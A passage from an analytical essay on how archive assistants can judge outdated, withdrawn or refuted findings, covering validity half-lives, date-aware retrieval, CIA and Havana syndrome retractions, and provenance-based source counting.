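$$P(\text{still valid at age } t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the median lifetime, the age by which half of such findings have lapsed. The curve assumes that a finding is equally likely to lapse in every year of its life.

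Medicine has a good measurement of $m$. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, which combine the results of all suitable trials on a medical question. They looked for new evidence important enough to justify an update, such as a result gaining or losing statistical significance, or an effect changing in size by at least half. The median time to such evidence was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), so $\lambda = 0.693/5.5 \approx 0.126$ a year. For a ten-year-old review, the curve gives $e^{-1.26} \approx 28\%$, with a range of 22% to 40% across the confidence interval.

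The study's other figures provide a check on the curve:

| Time since publication | Out of date according to the curve | Out of date in the study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| 1 year | 12% | 15% |
| 2 years | 22% | 23% |

The fit is good at two years but poor at the start. Some reviews were already out of date when they appeared, because new trials came out between the last search for evidence and publication. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median gap of eight months and argues that readers should judge how current a review is by the date of its last search. Only 47% of the abstracts it examined gave that date. For an internal report, the equivalent is the date when its authors stopped collecting data.

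Starting the same curve at the last search would overstate the early risk. In the study by Shojania and colleagues, only 4% of reviews were out of date one year after the search, and 11% after two years. The risk seems to start low and then rise, so a constant rate is only a rough approximation.

The rate also has to suit the subject. Cardiovascular reviews went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 5.3. On this curve, multiplying $\lambda$ by 2.7 would cut the median lifetime from 5.5 years to about two. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for fields that publish very quickly.

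These figures don't apply to procurement rules or flood assessments, but an organisation can measure its own. Staff could check 50 three-year-old findings of one kind. If 20 still apply, then $\lambda = \ln(50/20)/3 \approx 0.31$, and the median lifetime is about 2.3 years.

### Why age alone proves nothing

Age can be a badly misleading guide, as applying the medical rate to the dam shows. In 2026, Review B is five years old, emergency plan C is four and briefing D is two. The curve gives them probabilities of 53%, 60% and 78% of still holding, so C and D, which have the wrong figure, look more reliable than B, which has the right one. The curve estimates how often new evidence overtakes a finding that was reasonable when written. It doesn't account for errors present from the start, or for newer documents that copied them.

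The absence of a correction can be informative, but only if somebody would have filed one. Let $s$ be the survival estimate, and let $c$ be the chance that the archive would contain a notice if the finding had lapsed. If staff never put a notice on a sound finding, then for a finding without one

$$P(\text{still valid}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-c)}.$$

For the ten-year-old review, $s = 0.28$. In an archive where staff record 90% of lapses, the lack of a notice raises the estimate to about 80%. If they record only 20%, it rises to 33%. These values of $c$ are invented, but many collections probably resemble the second case. According to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, 63% of the 8,141 reviews of medical interventions published by Cochrane, a systematic-review network, had never been updated. Some of those reviews no doubt still hold, but nobody can infer that from the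 lack of an update.

The estimate is most useful for deciding what to check first. It falls to a chosen level $p$ at age $m\log_2(1/p)$, so an organisation that wanted to recheck medical reviews once the estimate reached 80% would do so after about 1.8 years. An assistant could use the same threshold to start searching for a newer finding, but it shouldn't present the percentage to users as the probability that a particular report is right.

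### Searching with dates

Time-aware retrieval uses dates during the search. A full version has four steps:

1. Score how relevant each passage is to the question.
2. Score its date, either for recency or for closeness to the date in the question.
3. Find passages that give competing versions of the same fact.
4. Remove the obsolete versions, or label them.

Cao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Re3*, describe a system that combines relevance and dates in a single score. A small model first extracts the year, month and day from the question and from each passage. The system then uses these to adjust each embedding $\mathbf{e}$:

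$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{final}} = (1+\alpha\boldsymbol{\gamma})\odot\mathbf{e} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

The vectors $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ depend on the date, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the scaling, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Training moves a question closer to passages about the right date and further from passages about the same subject but a different date.

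For the last two steps, a language model reads the top passages together and extracts the facts that bear on the question. Suppose the user wants the weather in Shreveport on 30 November, and the search has found forecasts issued on 19 and 24 November. The system treats them as competing versions and takes the most recently published one as correct. It then scores each passage +1 if it supports this version or −1 if it contradicts it, and removes passages with negative scores.

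Re3 answered 87.3% of the weather questions correctly, compared with 69.8% for the best alternative. This gain of 17.6 percentage points is the paper's headline relative gain of "up to 25.2%". The average relative gain over six datasets was 9.7%.

The filter for outdated passages contributed little of this gain. With neither component, accuracy on the weather questions was 49.8%. Adding only the filter raised it to 54.4%, while adding only the date-aware search raised it to 84.5%. On two other datasets that Cao and colleagues built, the filter added half a point or less. The most relevant result for archives comes from Ouyang and colleagues' Wikipedia-based test of outdated facts, whose questions contain no dates. The filter raised accuracy there from 59.0% to 63.4%, a useful improvement that still left more than a third of the questions without a correct answer.

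Many documents don't give exact dates. An old assessment may refer to "the years after the reorganisation", which a newcomer can't date. *DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses a small language model to turn such phrases into date ranges, so that "a few years after the war" becomes 1946 to 1949 in a question about the Second World War. The system keeps a passage if its date range overlaps the period in the question.

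Ordinary similarity scores can't establish which of two dates came first, because the similarity of $A$ to $B$ is the same as that of $B$ to $A$. A system therefore needs to compare the dates explicitly.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Wikipedia passages that a language model had rewritten with vague dates. They measured how often the top five results included a passage from the right period. This happened 67.1% of the time with MPNet, the embedding model they built on, and 77.7% with their method. But BGE, a stronger embedding model, reached 74.3% without special handling of time, so switching to it would have given most of the improvement.

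The worked example shows a weakness of the overlap rule. Its question is about Cold War events before 1975. One passage compares the Cold War with Napoleonic alliances, so the model gives it the interval 1799–1991, which overlaps the period in the question and passes the filter. A long institutional history would pass for the same reason. The rule also selects passages only by period, so it can't determine which of two findings about the same period is correct.

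Users' dates can be wrong too. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about "two months ago" when the fact is three months old. A strict date filter would remove the right evidence, so the system uses a matching date only to raise a passage's rank. An archive assistant should probably do the same with dates users remember, and filter strictly only by dates from reliable records.

### What models can and can't do with dates

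Once a search has found the passages, the model still has to reason about their dates. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, on facts that change over time. In one test, the question was about a past date and the supplied passage was about a later time. For example, the question might be who was US president in July 2007, with a passage about the November 2024 election. In another test, the question was about the present and the passage was about the past. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

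| Model | Past question, no passage | Past question, newer passage | Present question, no passage | Present question, older passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

On average, the newer passage reduced accuracy by 48% in relative terms and the older one by 18%. Three of the five models account for most of the difference, and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse with the older passage than with the newer one. Still, the result matters for archives, where many questions are about what officials knew or what a rule required at the time. Retrieving only the latest documents could cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly.

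Dates in a misleading passage helped some models avoid repeating it. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates, the share of GPT-4o's answers that repeated the passage rose from 15% to 40%. Phi-4 repeated it 78% of the time even with the dates.

The models were good at putting two events in order when the prompt included their dates, and GPT-4o was right 95% of the time. They were much worse at questions such as who held an office 2,130 days after a given date. GPT-4o had the best score, 45%, which rose to 60% when the question used years instead of days. These questions also required the model to remember who held the office, so arithmetic was only part of the difficulty. Current models are probably much better at such sums, but developers have no reason to use a language model to compare dates when ordinary software can do it exactly. The newer models that Sobhani and colleagues tested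 on customs documents still had difficulty deciding which version of a rule applied on a given date.

The pattern in the table may also reflect recency bias, an unjustified preference for newer text. This would be especially harmful where a language model ranks search results, because the right document might never reach the model that writes the answer. Zhu and colleagues tested answers rather than rankings, so their evidence on this is indirect. An organisation can test its own ranking model by submitting the same passages twice, swapping their dates the second time. For a question about something that doesn't change, such as the year a dam opened, the order should stay the same.

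### When the newest document is the wrong one

Re3 and MemStrata both assume that the latest version of a fact is correct. Cao and colleagues state this assumption openly and restrict their method to authoritative sources. The assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts, but it fails in several ways for institutional archives.

A new memo may repeat an old error. MemStrata's rule would correctly retire Report A's figure when Review B arrived in 2021, but it would retire Review B's figure when emergency plan C restated the old 1-in-1,000-year figure a year later. Re3's filter would keep the figure in briefing D because D is the newest, and remove Review B from the results. The assistant would then have no document with the right answer. A safer rule would let a document supersede a finding only if it presents new evidence on the point or explicitly revises the earlier finding, and plan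 C and briefing D do neither.

Drafts cause a similar problem. If someone clears out a shared drive in 2025 and uploads a 2018 draft of Report A, the draft becomes the archive's newest file about the spillway. Each record needs a field that shows whether it is a draft or an approved version, and a draft should never supersede an approved finding.

Date stamps can be wrong across a whole collection. When an organisation moves its files to a new system, the software may replace every creation date with the date of the move. A search that favours recent documents would then treat a 1998 policy and its 2020 replacement as equally recent. Software should prefer the date printed in the document to the one attached to the file, and leave the field empty if neither is credible.

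Reversals are harder to catch. In the timeout example from Jiang and colleagues, the setting went back to 30 seconds. If the person who changed it back wrote only "undid last month's change", the newest message with a number in it is still the one with 60. To find the right answer, a system has to follow the whole sequence of changes, which it can't do if it deletes retired values.

For questions about the past, Cao and colleagues recommend relaxing or disabling the recency filter, and suggest future systems detect such questions automatically. An archive assistant could do this with the two timelines. It would work out which date the user means and whether they want the facts or what people believed, then search the matching records. If the wording is ambiguous, as in "What was the spillway's capacity in 2020?", the assistant can give both figures in a sentence.

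Even an official new edition may contain no new evidence. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined 171 updated reviews and found new trials in only 60 of them. The other updates may have improved the methods or the wording. An assistant comparing two editions should therefore check when each one's evidence ends, rather than rely on their publication dates. A newer official position can also be worse than the one it replaced.

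## When the withdrawal itself is disputed

An organisation can withdraw a sound report, just as it can issue a bad one. An assistant that finds a withdrawal notice may still reason that the agency withdrew the report, so the findings are false. For that to follow, all of these have to be true:

- The notice withdraws the document, and doesn't merely order a revision.
- The agency acted because of a fault in the evidence or the reasoning.
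- The fault affects the finding that the user is asking about.
- The remaining evidence points against the finding, and doesn't just leave the question open.

A withdrawal notice usually establishes only that an authority no longer endorses a document. What else a reader can conclude depends on the reason given, the evidence shown and the independence of whoever decided.

Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Let $F$ mean that the finding is false, $T$ that it is true, and $W$ that the authority withdrew it:

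$$\frac{P(F\mid W)}{P(T\mid W)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(T)}\times\frac{P(W\mid F)}{P(W\mid T)}$$

Before treating a withdrawal as a refutation, an assistant would have to estimate how much more likely the authority is to withdraw a false finding than a true one. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding has a 20% chance of being false, or odds of 1 to 4. If the authority is ten times as likely to withdraw a false finding as a true one, the withdrawal raises those odds to 10 to 4, or about 71%. If the authority would have withdrawn the finding either way, perhaps because it disliked the subject, the chance stays at 20%.

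A withdrawal can be weak evidence that a finding is wrong. Collins, Cohen and Holmes report in *DNI Gabbard recalls classified report on Venezuela in highly unusual move* that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had the National Security Agency recall a report even though the agency's staff affirmed that it was accurate. They cite people familiar with the matter. If their account is right, the recall gives no reason to doubt the report's findings.

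### The CIA's 19 products

On 20 February 2026, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 intelligence products from the past decade. The CIA (2026) said the products did not meet its standards of analytic tradecraft and "failed to be independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of presidential appointees, had identified the products, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed with the board. The board examined about 300 reports, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 'Biased' Reports After Probe* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting.

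The CIA released redacted versions of three reports, on women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020). The agency did not specify in its announcement which reports it was retracting and which it was revising. It retracted 17 and revised two, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*.

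A senior CIA official told reporters that two reports had relied on public information from advocacy groups such as Planned Parenthood. The official also complained that one 2021 assessment weighed in on foreign political debates instead of discussing actual threats of violence. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. Lyngaas's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* reports that Cotton wrote he had been sending such reports back for years because they contained no intelligence. Some supporters wanted the CIA to go further. RedState's *CIA Admits Political Bias in Obama-Era Intelligence* (2026) quotes a commentator who complained that the agency had not addressed the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election.

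Critics objected to both the process and the verdict. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that analytic standards matter but argued that intelligence professionals should apply them. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), published by his office, he warns against letting a politically appointed body dictate which analysis is acceptable. Brian O'Neill, a retired senior CIA executive, read the three released reports and defended them in *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian. He found that they made clear judgments, cited reporting and gave no policy advice.

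In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) makes the most direct argument about a finding, the 2021 judgment by CIA analysts that women were becoming key players in the white extremist movement, with newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. Stabile points to Dallas Humber, a propagandist and recruiter for the Terrorgram Collective, who was sentenced in 2025 to 30 years in prison for crimes that included soliciting the murder of federal officials.

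The argument over political pressure has continued. In July, Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) discussed a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was compromising objectivity. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) presents such measures as a way to restore trust. Its *Transparency* lists reforms that include the removal of "politicized leadership" and new guidance on keeping analysis rigorous when agencies use AI.

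### The two Havana syndrome assessments

Since 2016, US diplomats, intelligence officers and others have reported unexplained dizziness, headaches and cognitive problems, often after hearing a strange sound. The government calls these cases anomalous health incidents, and the press calls them Havana syndrome. In 2023, most US intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) largely kept that judgment. Two agencies dissented in part. They thought it about as likely as not that another country or group had built a weapon able to cause some of the symptoms, or had already used one.

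Gabbard rescinded both assessments in June 2026, shortly before leaving office. A deputy director signed the memo on 11 June and addressed it to the whole intelligence community, according to 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons, citing an ODNI official. Analysts had allegedly excluded intelligence that did not support their conclusions, mischaracterised sources, suppressed alternative analyses and relied on an "ethically flawed medical study". According to the memo, they also limited the collection of new intelligence to protect a conclusion that rested on an absence of evidence. Gabbard told the agencies to review the subject further.

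Rick Crawford, Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called the Havana Syndrome assessments "flawed, fraudulent, and manufactured" in a committee statement, and argued that officials had used them to discredit the people affected and impede their medical care. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the medical study, made a narrower complaint. He notes in New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment* that the study was still under way when the 2023 assessment came out, and that the NIH had not designed it to find out whether an adversary was involved.

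Supporters of a foreign explanation also have some physical evidence. A 2022 intelligence panel found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some cases. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* that the government later spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian components.

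Lillis also sets out the case for the assessments. Symptoms varied from person to person, doctors sometimes ran tests long after the symptoms began, and officials said that other causes explained the vast majority of cases. William Burns, the CIA director under President Biden, took the job expecting the agencies to find Russia responsible, but gradually changed his mind as analysts kept reporting no definitive evidence. Officials who defended the assessments also stressed that they did not doubt the injuries were real. According to HSToday's *Intelligence Community Agencies Find It Unlikely That Foreign Adversary Caused 'Havana Syndrome'*, the agencies judged in 2023 that medical analysis had moved away from adversary involvement as an explanation since the first cases.

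On 8 December 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) released a further report, accusing the CIA of covertly influencing medical findings and its analysts of mischaracterising how reliable the medical evidence was. The committee says the documents it gave Gabbard led to the recall, and that its investigation produced two criminal referrals. Scribner (2026), in *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour*, writes that the report is based on 74 interviews and roughly 45,000 pages of documents. Jim Himes, the committee's top Democrat, disputed some findings but agreed that officers had been mistreated. The CIA said it had given investigators extensive access, and Bhattacharya promised an inquiry into how NIH conducted its studies. Scribner notes that the report does not establish what caused the illness or whether a foreign adversary was responsible.

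### From the withdrawal to the finding

Most published objections to the CIA products concern what analysts should study and whose information they should use. These may be good reasons to withdraw a report, but they aren't evidence that women play a smaller part in extremist groups than the analysts thought. If a factual claim rested on an advocacy group's figures, an assistant should look for confirmation elsewhere. Stabile's evidence supports the finding but doesn't address the official complaint that the subject was a poor use of the CIA's time.

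The objections to the Havana assessments bear more directly on the conclusion. If analysts left out contrary intelligence, they were too confident. But rescinding an estimate of "very unlikely", which Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines as a probability of 5–20%, leaves the government without an official figure and doesn't raise the probability to 80–95%. Even the House committee, which calls the assessment erroneous, wants the government to develop an honest process for determining the cause.

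With both assessments withdrawn, an assistant could also go wrong by searching for the latest valid document, because the search would fall back on older ones. It might find the 2022 panel's view that pulsed energy was plausible, or the agencies' interim judgment from the same year that adversaries were not running a global campaign (described in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases IC assessment on AHIs*). Nobody reinstated either document as the government's position, and the answer would depend on which one the search ranked first.

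The same thing could happen with the dam if its owner withdrew Review B because the reviewers failed to disclose a business interest. A system that simply removes B would present Report A as current again, even though nobody has shown that A's flow data was right. Withdrawing a correction should reopen the question, and an assistant should treat the earlier finding as current only if someone with authority has restored it or the evidence supports it.

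Independence is hard to judge in both cases. Presidential appointees selected the CIA products, and Stabile notes that one appointee, Devin Nunes, became prominent by disputing intelligence on Russian interference. Gabbard acted after sustained pressure from a committee whose chair had already rejected the 2023 assessment. But a report's defenders can have interests too. Analysts have reputations to protect, O'Neill used to work for the CIA, and the House committee alleges that the agency interfered with the medical evidence it later relied on. An assistant should therefore tell the user who made the decision and who contests it, without treating anyone's motive as proof that the finding is right or wrong.

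Published evidence helps more, because a sceptical reader can check it. Outsiders can read three of the CIA products, at least in redacted form, and compare them with the objections. For the Havana assessments, press accounts of the June memo list kinds of fault but don't identify the intelligence that analysts excluded. The December report gives details about the medical research, although much of the committee's other material remains classified.

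### Retractions that leave the data standing

Scientific journals have more experience with withdrawing work for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), retractions are meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. The journal's editor makes the final decision unless they are compromised or have a conflict of interest.

Papers can be retracted for reasons other than unreliable data. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2019) included plagiarism, and Retraction Watch reports that the current version, from September 2025, also covers papers whose authorship nobody can verify. However, COPE advised in its 2019 summary that retraction was usually inappropriate if there was a dispute over who deserved authorship credit but no reason to doubt the findings.

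What an assistant can conclude therefore varies with the reason:

| Reason for retraction | What it usually means for the finding |
|---|---|
| Plagiarism | The copied finding may be sound, but the assistant should cite the original and count it once |
| Lack of proper consent | The measurements may be accurate, though pressure to take part can distort the sample |
| Authorship that nobody can verify | Nobody can vouch for the data, so the paper offers little support |
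| Serious error in the analysis | The finding needs recalculating, and may or may not survive |
| Fabricated data | The paper offers no support, though other studies still might |

The NIH study of Havana syndrome shows why an assistant should separate ethical objections from evidential ones. NIH ended the study after an internal investigation raised concerns about informed consent. One CIA officer testified that officials repeatedly told him he had to join it before he could get treatment at a military hospital. That is a serious ethical charge, but it doesn't make a brain scan inaccurate. The timing of the evaluations is a stronger reason to doubt the study's conclusions about injury. Scribner reports that some took place more than 1,400 days after the symptoms, when an injury might no longer have been detectable.

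Some journals also replace a retracted paper with a corrected version. SBMU, an Iranian medical university that publishes journals, considers this when an error seems unintentional, the underlying science appears valid and the new version passes further review. The journal then shows the extent of the changes in an appendix. An assistant that saw only the word "retracted" would discard a finding that the journal still publishes, perhaps with a different number. The two CIA products recalled for revision may be similar.

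### Refuted but never withdrawn

The opposite case, in which a finding has been refuted but not withdrawn, is probably more common in ordinary archives. For example, the reviewers refuted the figure in Report A on the dam in 2021, but the owner never withdrew it. Curveball's reports on Iraq were not withdrawn until about seven months after investigators found them to be false.

Journals can be slow as well. COPE tells editors who are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed not to wait for uncooperative authors or the result of a university's investigation, but it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that publishing a notice can take many months even after the journal has decided to retract. Some journals take years to start investigating. In its newer guidance, COPE recommends an expression of concern if resolving a credible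 problem will take several months, and allows it to remain permanently if nobody can resolve the problem.

An assistant can't treat every published criticism as a refutation. Crawford (2024), in *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents*, attacked the 2023 assessment's integrity eighteen months before the recall, so the assessment was seriously disputed while the agencies still stood by it. An assistant that followed official status alone would have given "very unlikely" as the answer on 10 June 2026 and dropped it on 12 June, although nothing about the cause of the illness had changed.

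Criticism of how a finding was produced can also leave the finding intact. In July 2025, the CIA released a review criticising how agencies had produced the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, but Lyngaas reports that the review did not directly contradict any earlier intelligence. An assistant should call a finding refuted only if there is evidence against the finding itself, such as corrected data, a failed replication or a contradictory measurement. It should also check whether the original authors have responded.

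### Defer to the institution or report the evidence too

One policy is for the assistant to defer to the status the institution currently gives each document. It uses documents that are in force, ignores those that aren't, and leaves disputes to the people responsible for them. This policy is easy to audit and gives staff their employer's official position, which they often need. Senior officials may also have seen restricted evidence that the assistant can't reach, and most withdrawals are probably uncontroversial.

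The best objection to deference is that it lets whoever controls the status field erase inconvenient findings. A new manager could withdraw an awkward safety assessment, and the assistant would stop mentioning it the same day. Defenders can reply, correctly, that inspectors, courts and legislators are better placed than software to challenge a bad withdrawal, but those bodies can act only if someone notices the problem and the records survive. Staff who search only through the assistant might never learn that the assessment existed.

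The assistant can instead report the document's status and the evidence separately. It tells the user that the institution has withdrawn the document, who decided this and why, and then describes the evidence for and against the finding. It can do the same when experts have refuted a finding that is still in force.

The strongest objection here is that the assistant would be second-guessing the organisation that uses it. Staff could use its answers to get around a legitimate decision. A language model may also judge the evidence badly, and an author who fabricated data can prolong a "dispute" just by denying the fabrication. An organisation that has properly withdrawn a dangerous procedure doesn't want its assistant making a case for it.

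Much of this objection concerns what users may do, which the employer can still decide. If a hospital withdraws a dosing guideline, the assistant should immediately stop recommending the dose, even if some doctors object. It can still explain their objections to a researcher who asks. It can also report that Warner contests the CIA's decision, or that Himes disputes parts of the House report, without ruling in their favour. To avoid inventing disputes, the assistant can require a specific challenge to the finding, with evidence, and ignore a bare denial.

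The worry about the model's judgement is harder to answer, because choosing which evidence to mention is a judgement, and a model could favour one political side. An organisation can test for this by giving the assistant the same withdrawal twice, with the parties' names swapped, and checking that it describes the evidence the same way. The organisation should also let staff see the sources and correct the record when the assistant has missed something.

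For questions about facts, the better default is to report a finding's official status separately from the evidence, because a withdrawn finding may be true and a current one may be false. Deferring to the institution suits questions about what it currently holds or permits. For example, "What is the US government's assessment of Havana syndrome?" and "Did a foreign government cause it?" need different answers, and the June memo is much more relevant to the first.

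Separate reporting also requires the organisation to keep the withdrawn document, or at least a record of it. According to the Washington Post's account in New Kerala, the CIA planned to delete the retracted products from its databases so that policymakers could no longer consult them. An assistant searching those databases might then find a briefing that cites the 2021 report but not the report itself or the reason for its removal. An organisation that has to remove a document from general use can leave an entry with the title, the date of withdrawal, the reason and the name of the office that decided, so that authorised staff could still request the original.

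## Tracing the conclusions that rest on a bad finding

Withdrawing a finding doesn't correct the documents that rely on it. If the dam's owner withdraws Report A, somebody still has to find emergency plan C and briefing D, which repeat its figure, and decide which of their conclusions still hold. The links between documents also show how many separate sources a claim has, which matters when an assistant finds several documents that agree.

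### Provenance as a graph

Provenance is the recorded chain from a claim back to the sources it rests on. These chains branch and join, so software can store them as a graph, with a link from each claim to whatever its author relied on. Following the links back from a claim leads to its roots, the original observations or analyses that rest on nothing else in the archive. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) defines the roots of a record $r$ in terms of its parents, the records it came from:

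$$\operatorname{Roots}(r)=\begin{cases}\{r\} & \text{if } r \text{ has no parents}\\ \bigcup_{p\,\in\,\text{parents}(r)}\operatorname{Roots}(p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the spillway figure, C relies only on A, and D relies only on C, so all three count as one source. Review B relies on none of them and counts as a separate source. The archive therefore has one source for each figure, although three documents give the old figure and only one gives the new one.

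The links need to connect individual claims rather than whole documents. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a measurement on one question and have separate evidence on another. If the emergency planners took their flood figure from A and their population figures from a census, withdrawing A should not affect the population figures. *Micropublications* describes a data model for biomedical papers that links claims to their supporting evidence.

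### Withdrawing a claim step by step

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a method for following such links. He designed it for programs that draw conclusions from assumptions and later have to drop some of those assumptions. The program stores one or more justifications for each claim, each of which is a set of claims that together support it. A claim is "in" if at least one justification holds and "out" if none does, so an "out" claim may still be true.

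Suppose that the planners drew two conclusions, C1 and C2, and that the archive holds these justifications:

| Claim | Justifications |
|---|---|
| A: the spillway can pass a 1-in-1,000-year flood | The 2019 analysis |
| C1: the village needs no evacuation plan for smaller floods | A |
| C2: a major flood would cut off the valley road | A, or a 2020 road survey by itself |
| D: the village is safe in all but the rarest floods | C1 |

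In simplified form, withdrawing A works as follows:

1. Mark A as out.
2. Follow the links forward from A and mark every claim they reach as undecided. This covers C1, C2 and D.
3. Look for an undecided claim with a justification whose parts are all in. C2 has one, the road survey, so it goes back in.
4. Repeat step 3 until no other claim qualifies, then mark the rest, C1 and D, as out.

The method also handles claims that support only each other. If a 2025 edition of the plan cited briefing D for C1, C1 and D would be each other's only justification. Neither could be restored, because each would need the other to be restored first.

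Doyle's justifications can depend on the absence of a claim. An archive could accept A's figure unless a review has refuted its flow data, so A would go out as soon as staff filed B. But if the owner later withdrew B, the software would wrongly restore A's figure. The archive can prevent this by storing the challenge to A's data as a separate claim that stays in until someone resolves it.

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gives archives a common vocabulary for these links. Its relation *wasDerivedFrom* would connect plan C to Report A, and *wasRevisionOf* would connect a corrected edition of A to the original. *wasInvalidatedBy* connects a record to the event that ended its use, such as the owner's withdrawal of A, and can include the time. Invalidation in PROV means something has ceased to exist or expired, so it doesn't imply that the content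 was false. PROV also has no relation for "refutes", and Review B is a separate document rather than a new edition of A, so the archive would have to define its own relation between them.

### Three reports or one source

Truth maintenance treats every claim as in or out, but a claim that loses one of its supports may just become less likely. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a report supporting it multiplies the odds by 4. Three reports then give very different results depending on their roots:

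| Situation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | $\tfrac14 \times 4^3 = 16$ | 94% |
| Three reports from one source | $\tfrac14 \times 4 = 1$ | 50% |
| The one source is withdrawn | $\tfrac14$ | 20% |

Someone who mistakes the second situation for the first will be too confident, as readers of Curveball's 100 reports were. Withdrawing the original report makes the mistake worse if its two repeats stay in the archive. A reader who counts the repeats as independent evidence gets odds of $\tfrac14 \times 4^2 = 4$, or a probability of 80%, when the correct probability is 20%.

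Reports can also be partly dependent, for example if two consultants separately interpret readings from the same river gauge. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for $k$ sources whose errors are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$. Together they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5. If this roughly holds for the reports above, the odds become $\tfrac14 \times 4^{1.5} = 2$, or 67%.

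### Whether models count copies as confirmation

Many models treat copies as extra evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each claim came with one or more news reports from invented outlets, and the model had to judge whether the claim was true or false. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model accepted as true.

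| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The note worked perfectly for Gemini 2.5 Pro on identical copies, but when the researchers attached a similar note to the differently worded reports, the model still accepted 36% of the claims. This matters for archives because people usually reword a finding when they reuse it. More copies didn't always increase acceptance, though. Llama and phi4 both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

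*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models with sets of web pages about invented subjects. In one set, every page gives 1204 as the year a town was founded, and the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. Across 100 such cases, seven models presented the claim as established 29–96% of the time. The other five, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so at most 5% of the time. These five also accepted 79–100% of claims backed by independent primary records, so caution alone doesn't explain their results.

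Some of the good results came from the wording of the weak source, so Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of cases in neutral language, in which only the citation links showed whether the pages had one origin or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of the 100 cases with one origin and 93 of the 100 with two. o3 did so in 12 and 71, and Opus 4.8 in 0 and 50. None of the other nine models changed its answer nearly as much. GPT-4o called the claim established in all 200 cases.

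Newer models don't necessarily give more weight to independent evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured how far models' choices between two conflicting claims shifted when the reports had independent evidence behind them. The shift was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and less than one point for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which almost always sided with the source that had the better record.

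A system can instruct the model to count each source once, but it should do so only for reports that its provenance records identify as copies. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on puzzles with an exact right answer, in which two sources each made three reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly, which made their answers worse when a source's three reports had independent errors, because they ignored useful evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error when the reports were independent and reduced it by about the same amount when they were copies.

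### How far bad findings spread

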